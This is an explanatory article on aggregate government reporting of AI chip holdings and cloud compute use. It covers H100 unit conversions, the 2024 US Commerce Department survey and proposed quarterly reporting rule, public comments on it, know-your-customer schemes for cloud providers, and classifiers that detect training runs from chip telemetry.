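# Aggregate reporting of compute purchases and cloud usage for AI oversight

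## What can be counted: chips, clusters and cloud use

Aggregate compute reporting is a form of AI oversight in which companies tell a government how much computing power they buy, hold or use, and the government adds the reports together. "Compute" means both this computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Most of the hardware consists of AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centres, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips, networked into a cluster so that they can work on one job. Developers either buy the chips or rent them from a compute provider, which may be a large cloud company or a smaller one that rents out only AI chips. Both buying and renting leave records, such as invoices, shipping papers, inventory lists and monthly bills. A reporting scheme combines some of these records into totals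 by company, country or quarter.

### Why governments look at compute

Chips can be counted, unlike ideas, and they can't be copied at almost no cost, as a dataset or a published algorithm can. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard version of the argument based on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and credit Hwang (2018) as among the first to see it. They argue that compute matters a great deal for the most capable models and that governments can observe and restrict it.

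Their evidence for the first claim is mainly historical. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years over the same era. Developers made up the difference by spending more and buying more chips, and growth that comes from purchases shows up in purchase records. Developers had good reason to spend, since researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase.

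The second claim rests on four properties of compute. Large clusters are detectable because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, and a building that can supply that much power needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but do not do so for data, algorithms or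 talent. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, though the ranking is hard to dispute.

Sastry and colleagues sketch policies that include mandatory reports of training compute from cloud companies and developers, and an international register of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that governments can rule out covert, dangerous AI development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. Even a complete count of chips meets only the first condition, and the same paper warns that developers may come to use other types of compute.

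Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is "only a high-level proxy for a model's capabilities", and capability is itself an imperfect guide to risk. Algorithms improve, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute each year. A narrow, specialised system may be dangerous even if it uses very little. Most AI compute also goes to running finished models rather than training new ones. Google estimated that running models took 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Nvidia and Amazon put the share of such work at 80% or more. A very large total may therefore come from running a popular chatbot. Compute figures can help a regulator decide which companies to question, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous those companies' models are.

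### One chip from factory to user

Nvidia designs the H100, TSMC manufactures it, and other companies assemble and test the finished part. A manufacturer knows how many chips it made and for which designer, but not where they end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the United States Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out extra checks for companies at this stage in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Manufacturers now send BIS quarterly reports on certain designers among their customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would go further and have chip makers and their suppliers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. A count at the factory includes chips that a company designs for its own data centres and never sells, which a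 report on sales would miss.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) maps Nvidia's sales channels for AI chips. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete machines from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. Still others buy from resellers, which get their stock from a handful of big distributors. The resellers are numerous, small and scattered around the world. Nvidia can report exactly what it sold and to whom, but its buyer may be two or three sales away from the company that runs the chips.

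If the chip leaves the United States, the exporter files the shipment's details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read the filing. Purchase orders, invoices and bills of lading support it. These documents show that the goods moved, but not where they are now.

The data-centre owner could give the best count of chips in place, because it has serial numbers, a map of the racks and a log of what arrived. But according to Avellar and Grunewald, the general record-keeping rules for exports do not require inventory logs. Only certain approved foreign data centres must keep them and report twice a year. An inventory can also be false. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. Non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers allegedly stood in for the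 missing servers during inspections, so checking the stickers alone would not have revealed the substitution.

The owner of the chips is often a compute provider that rents them out. The provider records which customer had which part of a cluster, for how long, and how many hours it billed. It may also have data on how heavily the chips were used or how much power they drew. It usually does not know what the customer was computing, and if the customer is a reseller, it may not even know who the end user is. The end user has the strongest reason to withhold information but knows everything that interests a regulator: whether the job trained a new model or ran an existing one, how large it was, and what it was for.

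A government can get the most complete count of chips from companies near the start of the supply chain, but it has to ask cloud providers or users how the chips are used. If it adds up the answers from all of them without correcting for overlap, it will count the same chip several times.

### Units, and one H100 in each of them

Companies along the compute supply chain keep their records in different units, and converting between them requires assumptions. The conversion is easiest to follow for a single chip.

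NVIDIA's data sheet lists the standard H100, the SXM version, with a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion on 8-bit numbers. An operation is one arithmetic step, and the bit length is the amount of memory each number takes up. Both figures carry an asterisk, which means "with sparsity" according to a specification page from the University of Tübingen. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. Without it, the speeds are half as high, about 989 trillion at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

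United States export rules combine speed and bit length in one number, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second. The formula doubles it because each step contains a multiplication and an addition, and 2 × MacTOPS is the speed that data sheets usually list. Multiplying that speed by the bit length gives the H100 a TPP of 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 at 8 bits. When bit lengths give different results, the highest counts. The rule also excludes sparsity, so a company that copied the figures with the asterisk would report a TPP of nearly 32,000 and double its reported holdings.

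BIS adopted this definition because companies had complained that its earlier measure relied on the word "operations", which the rules did not define and the industry used inconsistently. Another advantage of TPP is that it can be summed across chips. Under regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, applicants for an export licence must add up the TPP of every chip in an order, so 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million.

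| Unit | What it measures | One H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Pieces of hardware | 1 |
| H100-equivalents | Performance relative to an H100 | 1 |
| Operations per second | Peak speed | About 989 trillion (16-bit), 1,979 trillion (8-bit) |
| TPP | Peak speed in trillions × bit length | About 15,800 |
| Chip-hours | Time rented or used | Up to 8,760 a year |
| Operations | Work done | Up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour (16-bit) |
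| Megawatts | Electrical power | 0.0007 for the chip, about 0.0013 with its share of the server |
| Dollars | Money paid | Depends on the price and date |

Counting chips is simple, but it treats a fast chip like a slow one. H100-equivalents correct for this by dividing each chip's performance by that of an H100, then adding the results. A chip can have more than one valid H100-equivalent, depending on which measure of performance is used. Nvidia's H100 NVL, for example, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 13,400, or 0.84 of a standard H100. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data to and from memory, is 3.9 terabytes per second against the standard chip's 3.35, or 1.16 of a standard H100. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps TPP and also asks exporters for memory bandwidth,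 the speed of connections between chips, and peak power.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate the total operations performed on a cluster by multiplying each chip's peak speed in operations per second by the number of chips, the seconds they were active and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reached. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, 20,000 H100s working for 90 days on 16-bit numbers perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 4.6 × 10²⁵ at 30% and 7.7 × 10²⁵ at 50%, though the provider's bill is the same in all three cases. A provider that cannot measure utilisation may have to use a standard assumption, and the total would then depend on it. Using 8-bit numbers could also double the count for the same chips and hours.

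Power draw is useful for estimating how many chips a site has because outsiders can sometimes learn it when they can't learn anything else. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, or nearly 1,300 watts per chip. If a site's servers draw 25.5 megawatts, an analyst who divides by 700 watts will estimate about 36,000 H100s instead of 20,000.

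Dollars are the easiest unit to collect, because every sale and bill already has a dollar amount, but the hardest to convert into an amount of computing. A million dollars of cloud spending buys 500,000 chip-hours at $2 each but only 250,000 at $4. If prices fall, spending can drop even while use rises.

### Stocks, flows and commitments

A stock is what exists on a date, such as the 20,000 H100s in a data centre on 30 June. A flow is what happens over a period, such as the 5,000 chips the owner bought between April and June or the chip-hours its customers used. Inventories record stocks, while invoices and usage logs record flows. In principle a regulator can work out the stock by adding up deliveries and subtracting what owners sold, moved or scrapped, but the subtraction is difficult in practice. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the export records BIS already holds show cumulative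 shipments, not what is on site now, so a chip stays in the total even after someone resells it or throws it away.

A commitment is a contract to buy or rent compute that has not yet been delivered. It counts toward neither the stock nor the flow of deliveries, but it is the earliest sign of where compute is going. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. Orders can be delayed, reduced or cancelled during that wait, so commitments are unreliable as a forecast. Adding them to installed chips gives a total that does not measure the compute in place on any date.

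The level of detail matters as much. A report on one company can say that it runs 20,000 H100s at a certain site, which an official can visit to check. An aggregate might say that all the providers in a country held 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of June, which an official can't check by inspection. But aggregates can reveal things that no single report contains. If a customer rents 5,000 chips from each of four providers, each provider sees a mid-sized client, and only a total for that customer shows that it has access to 20,000 chips. Calculating that total requires all four providers to identify the customer in the same way, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks that establish who the customer is and who controls it. Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information for this reason.

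Any reporting scheme can be assessed by who reports what, what the totals show, and how old the figures are when someone reads them. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, compute providers would report twice a year how many operations each large customer used, supported by bills and usage records. The totals would show how much computing a customer did but not what it was for. A 90-day training run that began on 1 January would be over by early April, but if the reports followed calendar half-years, officials would not read about it until July at the earliest.

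## The United States survey and proposed quarterly reports of 2024

In January 2024 the United States government required AI companies to answer a survey about their models and computing clusters. In September it proposed a rule that would have turned the survey into quarterly reports. Both steps followed from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports (Federal Register, 2023).

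Developers had to report on "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Their reports were to cover training plans, safety tests, and the ownership and protection of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, which is most of the information a government needs to count the large clusters in its country.

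The order also set provisional thresholds for models and computing clusters. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory reach 10²⁰ operations per second.

### The January survey

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Biden used the Act's Title VII, which allows the government to gather information, rather than Title I, which contains the Act's main power to compel companies. BIS had long used the Act to survey defence suppliers.

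BIS sent out the mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It went to companies that BIS had identified as developing dual-use models or planning to. This selection could have missed a company that owned a huge cluster and only rented it out, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that major compute providers answered too. The firm's list of likely questions under the later rule, based partly on the survey, includes the clusters a company owns, those it plans to acquire and its hardware capacity for developing models. Much of the survey concerned safety. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, mentioned questions about pauses in development, outside evaluators and benchmark scores in its comments.

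*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the survey as a pilot. The survey gave officials a snapshot of the companies they already knew about. According to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024), the survey regulations then in force required companies to report only after BIS issued a survey. The proposed rule would have required any company that crossed a threshold to report without being surveyed, even if BIS had never heard of it.

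### How the proposed rule would have worked

BIS published the draft in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. A company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with network links above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second.

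BIS left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

The networking threshold was three times the order's, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) also notes. BIS dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so two neighbouring buildings with fast enough links might have counted as one cluster. The machines only had to be "transitively" connected, meaning that if machine A links to B and B links to C, all three belong together. But the draft also specified "data center networking", and it is unclear whether that would have covered a long-distance link between two campuses.

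Under the proposal, companies would email notices to BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice due on 15 April would have to identify all activities planned up to 15 October, but the details would come later. BIS would send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a new version. The company would have seven days to answer clarifying questions, though it could ask for more time. BIS set no deadline for sending its questions.

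If a company decided on 16 April to buy a large cluster, its next notice would be due on 15 July. Even if BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers might not arrive until 14 August, four months after the decision, and corrections could continue into September.

Once a company had given notice, it had to keep reporting every quarter until it had filed seven reports in a row with nothing to declare. A company that sold its only large cluster would have stayed in contact with BIS for nearly two years. These nil reports are useful to anyone compiling totals, because without them an official can't tell a company that has left the field from one that has stopped complying. According to Mayer Brown, the penalty for not complying was up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which is tiny for a company that can afford such a cluster.

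The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. The training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibited BIS from publishing the answers unless the President determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. The draft did not provide for publishing totals. With so few companies, even a total could have revealed confidential information. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own holdings from the total and learn the other's.

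### The cluster trigger in H100s

At the H100's peak speeds without sparsity, the trigger comes to

10²⁰ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits

10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8 bits

The draft does not settle whether the 16-bit or the 8-bit speed applies, but BIS did exclude sparsity and add a note that a multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations. The order had not addressed either point. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, gives the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity, 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, reaching the order's threshold also takes 50,500 chips, and at the 8-bit speed with sparsity it takes only 25,300. The order's threshold could therefore have meant anything from 25,300 to 101,000 H100s, a factor of four, which the draft reduced to a factor of two.

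There is an argument for each of the remaining readings. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the chip's fastest speed, which favours 8 bits. But the peak had to be "for AI training", and a company that trained its models on 16-bit numbers could have argued that its 8-bit speed was irrelevant. BIS could have removed the ambiguity in the final rule by using TPP, the unit in its export controls, which is the same for an H100 at either bit length. BIS would still have had to choose a level, about 1.6 billion for 101,000 H100s or 0.8 billion for 50,500, but every company would then have applied the same one.

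The factor of two matters most for clusters between the two figures. A company with 80,000 H100s in one cluster had to report it on the 8-bit reading but not on the 16-bit reading. Two companies with identical hardware might have taken different legal advice, in which case the total would have included only one of them. The ambiguity also affects clusters that exceed the threshold on both readings. If BIS asked for total computing power in operations per second, the owner of 120,000 H100s could report 1.2 × 10²⁰ or 2.4 × 10²⁰, and a sum of such answers would be meaningless unless BIS also knew which bit length each respondent had used.

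CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, asked BIS for consistent guidance on measuring compute. SIIA made a similar request, and both recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CCIA also complained that the definition of a training run was unclear. BIS had defined it as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. For example, a developer might spend 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run and 5 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning. It would have to report if the two counted as one run, with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, but not if they counted as separate runs.

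### What the totals would have shown and missed

At best, BIS would have learned, up to six months ahead, which American companies were building or buying the largest clusters and which were planning the largest training runs. Like commitments, these plans would have been an early sign, but officials could not have added them up across notices without double counting. A cluster due in September, for example, would have belonged in both the April and July notices.

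It is less clear whether BIS would have known how much compute companies held on a given date. The order covered companies that "possess" a cluster, but the trigger in the draft was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one, which would record changes in holdings rather than the total. Elsewhere in the draft, BIS explained that companies that "have developed" large clusters would also report, and would keep filing for as long as they met the requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asks whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it has already reported, and CCIA and SIIA asked the same. CCIA suggested that such a company should only have to affirm that the cluster was still in operation, which would have been enough to keep a running count.

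The list of questions also omitted the location and capacity of clusters, although the order required companies to report both. BIS committed to asking about four topics: training activities, model weights, safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could still have asked about clusters. MIRI (2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that researches the long-term risks of AI, proposed adding them as a fifth topic. It wanted an inventory of chip types and quantities, the connections between chips, the power used, and any hardware sold or scrapped in the previous six months. With all of this information, BIS could have calculated the stock itself.

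The largest omission was clusters below the threshold. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, while a cluster of 20,000 H100s running on 16-bit numbers takes about 146 days. The smaller cluster's owner would not have had to report it under either reading of the threshold. An American developer that rented it for the full 146 days would have had to report the training run, so BIS would have learned about the model but not necessarily about the chips. An owner of four separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each would also have been exempt, despite having 160,000 chips in all.

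The rule mostly did not cover foreign owners. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under American law and their foreign branches, and to individuals located in the United States. It therefore covered an American company's own cluster in Europe but not a foreign company's cluster there, even one made up entirely of American chips. An American company's subsidiary formed under foreign law could probably have claimed to be outside the rule too, since it is not a branch.

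A report on a cluster also did not have to name the customers using it. A provider could report 150,000 H100s without saying whether one developer rented all of them or a thousand customers shared them. MIRI asked for information on customers who bought significant amounts of compute, including those below the reporting threshold, because a developer might split its purchases to avoid a report. It also asked providers to estimate how much of each cluster's work was training, running finished models, or unrelated to AI. MIRI acknowledged that providers would first have to find out what their customers were doing. The order had dealt with foreign cloud customers separately, through identity checks and reports by providers.

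Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, proposed a broader system on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. BIS would keep a register of large clusters, including the individual chips in them. Chip makers would report large purchases, data centres would report the models and numbers of their chips, and developers would report which hardware they had used. Chaudhry wanted all three to report mainly so that BIS could cross-check their reports, whereas under the draft it would have had only each company's own account. If a chip maker reported selling 60,000 chips to a company that had registered only 40,000, BIS would know to ask about the other 20,000.

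### The dispute over burden and timing

BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or about 83 hours a quarter. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber called this far too low, though none offered its own figure. The Chamber said a report would need work from staff who run clusters, staff who train and test models, business teams that forecast customers' demand for compute, and lawyers. It wanted annual reports. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports every six months, and CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) counters that the costs of reporting are minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters.

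The Center's argument is more convincing. At 40 hours a week, 333 hours is about eight weeks of work for one person, and even ten times that would be less than the work of two full-time employees at a company with at least 50,000 advanced chips. The companies' complaint is stronger for safety tests, which take experts time to describe, than for clusters, whose owners already know where their chips are. A rule limited to compute would have taken companies less time to comply with than the one BIS proposed.

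How often companies should report depends on how far ahead they have to look. With a six-month horizon, any activity planned well in advance would appear in two quarterly notices or one half-yearly notice, so half-yearly reporting would still leave no gap. Annual notices would leave half the year uncovered unless BIS extended the horizon to twelve months. MIRI considered quarterly notices appropriate and anything less frequent than every six months insufficient, so its minimum matched what CCIA and SIIA were offering.

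Fixed reporting schedules handle sudden changes of plan poorly. MIRI warned that a company could start a risky run just after filing a notice, and proposed that companies report unplanned runs above the threshold promptly, for example within one business week. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also recommends extra reports, because quarterly ones might miss rapid breakthroughs. A short notice would be a very small burden for a company, and would have eliminated most of the four-month delay between a decision and the answers to BIS's questions.

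### Secrecy, risk and legal authority

Supporters and opponents largely agreed that the data needed strong protection. A thief who obtained the reports would have learned where the largest clusters were and how their owners protected them. SIIA objected to sending the reports by email, noting that encrypting an attachment does little good if the password is sent to the same inbox. It suggested a secure portal and strict limits on what BIS collected, citing recent breaches of government-held data. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. CCIA and the Chamber wanted BIS to exempt the reports explicitly from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. MIRI accepted that the data was extremely sensitive but argued that this did not justify collecting too little. It proposed tiers of secrecy, with more protection for the location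 of model weights than for general information.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, raised a more basic objection for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group. She argued that compute is a poor measure of risk and that BIS should set thresholds by performance. MIRI partly agreed, estimating that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁶ model two years later with an eighth of the compute and would not have to report it. MIRI still thought compute was the best measure available and wanted BIS to revise the threshold regularly. Omaar's objection applies mainly to the threshold for models and less to a count of large clusters.

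Other critics argued that the government could not use the Defense Production Act this way at all. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which opposes much business regulation, called the rule an abuse of a Korean War-era law and asked BIS to withdraw it. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* treats the order as an example of overreach and calls on Congress to reconsider the Act.

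BIS had set out its legal case in the draft. The Act allows the President to obtain information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Manufacturers were putting AI models into military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, so BIS argued that the government needed to know how many companies were developing advanced models or had the hardware to do so. The argument is convincing for counting clusters, because industrial surveys have always measured productive capacity. It is less convincing for asking about tests of whether a model can copy itself, though BIS argued that defence companies had to prepare for enemies who would use such models.

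The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have settled the argument over the Act. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reports would continue unless the next administration ended them.

### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on models and clusters. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, so no company had sent a quarterly notice and BIS had not formally replied to the comments. The answers to the January 2024 survey stayed confidential because the Defense Production Act, rather than the order, protects them. They describe companies' clusters and plans in early 2024, so they are a poor guide to later years.

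The Act also authorizes surveys, so BIS could send companies another one-off survey without a new rule, but it would have to choose the recipients itself, as it did in 2024. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and the extension that Lawfare describes ran through September 2026, so any later survey depends on a further renewal. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a bill, H.R. 7688, that would change which officials make certain decisions under the Act and how its advisory committee works, but neither change would bring back the cluster reports.

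## Customer records kept by cloud providers

The quarterly notices that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have identified the owners of large clusters but not the customers who rented them. Compute providers know those customers because they have to bill them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States government set up a scheme in which providers would establish who their largest customers were, record how much compute each one used, and report some of these customers to the government.

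### Know-your-customer checks for compute

Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in export controls. In 2023 a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could still rent one through the cloud, and American providers had no duty to check who it was. Egan and Heim opposed a ban on such rentals because they thought American providers would lose business and Chinese customers would turn to other suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting, since a provider can end a customer's access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

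Egan and Heim took their method from banking. American banks must identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, and report suspicious activity. A compute provider would do the same for any customer above a threshold of total operations, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert their bills into operations. Providers would also set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

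If the threshold were the executive order's 10²⁶ operations, a customer renting 20,000 H100s would reach it in about 146 days, or 70 million chip-hours. The customer would set off the first warning after 73 days and the second after 117. If the provider had not completed its checks by day 146, it would have to cut the customer off. Egan and Heim expected few surprises of this kind, because customers who need thousands of chips negotiate with a sales team in advance, and most others never come close to the threshold.

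Cloud providers would collect a corporate customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and a unique identifier such as a tax number. They would also identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it, and check the details against government registers. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would watch for use that did not fit the explanation.

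The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as companies on American export blacklists, companies with unclear funding, or companies asking for far more compute than leading models typically needed. A government that received only these reports could not calculate how much compute all customers used in total.

The history of banking regulation suggests that reporting rules for cloud providers would need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the banking rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid them. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much lighter burden for compute providers, since only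 a handful of models in 2023 would have crossed their threshold. But they also expected the compute needed for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year. They wanted the government to review it regularly.

### Keeping records and reporting them

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger part in regulation for cloud providers, with four roles. As "securers", providers would protect models and data from theft. As "record keepers", they would store information about customers and their compute use. As "verifiers", they would check who customers are and whether their work matches what they declared. As "enforcers", they would restrict access for customers who broke the rules.

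Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty from keeping records. They argue that in many cases a provider should keep its records to itself and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. In other cases, such as a very large training run, the law could require a report without waiting for a request. If providers only kept records, officials could reconstruct one customer's activity after an incident, but they would have to approach every provider to learn how much compute the whole country had used. Heim and colleagues also suggest that governments collect aggregated and anonymised usage data to follow trends and find out who lacks access to compute.

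They would apply the same duties to companies that run AI work on their own clusters. Otherwise a large technology company could avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

Many providers have close ties to particular developers, which creates a conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic. A provider that has invested in one developer may also rent chips to that developer's rivals. Its records would then show how quickly a rival was expanding, and a duty to flag suspicious customers would let it flag the rival unfairly or overlook suspicious activity by its partner.

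Heim and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining these relationships, but expect oversight to have little effect on competition because it would cover only the few providers and customers that operate at the largest scale. That is a weak answer to this conflict, which arises among those same companies. Fixed rules would help more. If providers had to report every customer above a set number of chip-hours, they would have little discretion. Officials could also compare the provider's report with the developer's own, as Heim and colleagues recommend, and ask about any large difference.

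### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and read the privacy policies of several more. They found that providers already hold most of the information a regulator would need about how much compute a customer uses.

| Record | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can customers falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
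| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it down |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, with the same penalty |
| Content of the work | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

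A provider's figures for how much compute it rented out are therefore more reliable than its records of who rented it. A national total of chip-hours could be quite accurate even if a breakdown by customer was not.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how many operations a customer performed. A provider can work from the bill and an assumed utilisation, or it can use measurements, such as the chips' own counts of the instructions they have carried out. Measurements are more precise. Power draw is a rough substitute for them because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

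The estimate from the bill depends heavily on its assumptions. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the standard H100's 16-bit speed without sparsity, about 38,000 would be enough.

Either method gives only an upper limit for any single training run, since customers also use compute for experiments and for running finished models. Egan and Heim put a developer's total compute use at two to four times that of the training run. If a customer used 10²⁶ operations while developing a model, the final run may have used between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ of them.

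A provider can look for patterns in chip use and network traffic to find out what kind of work a customer is doing. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little external traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists similar signs and notes that some of the measurements could come from network switches as well as from the chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also ask large customers to declare what they are doing, then run an automatic check and follow up when the result is unclear.

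Reporting these records raises an obvious privacy concern. Egan and Heim point out that providers compete on confidentiality, and that some offer "confidential computing", which uses hardware features to prevent even the provider from seeing a customer's data. They expected the industry to react strongly to any rule that weakened this protection. However, they argue that chip-hours and cluster types reveal nothing about a customer's code or data, and that providers need this information for billing anyway. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly protect individuals, while the customers here are companies.

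These replies are convincing for records of use but less so for records of identity. Egan and Heim's list of details to collect includes the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of a company's owners, which are personal data. A regulator compiling totals would not need these details. It could leave them with the provider and receive only a code for each company.

### How well classification works

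The best evidence available to Heim and colleagues came from research computers. Classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, had distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy using measurements of the machines running the models. Heim and colleagues warned that real data centres vary more, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

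Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, studied the more relevant question of how to tell whether a chip is training a model. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs.

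Even with a false-positive rate of 3%, most of the classifier's alarms can be false, because most jobs in a data centre are not training. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. At these rates the classifier would flag nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 of the other 980, so three out of five alarms would be false. The errors matter less when estimating total usage. If training takes 20% of a provider's chip-hours, and the rates are the same for chip-hours as for jobs, the classifier would put training's share at about 22%. An official could use that estimate to follow a national trend, but should not accuse a customer based on one alarm.

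The classifier was also less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. A version that learned from one type of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on another, but versions that learned from consumer chips were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as other work, accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%.

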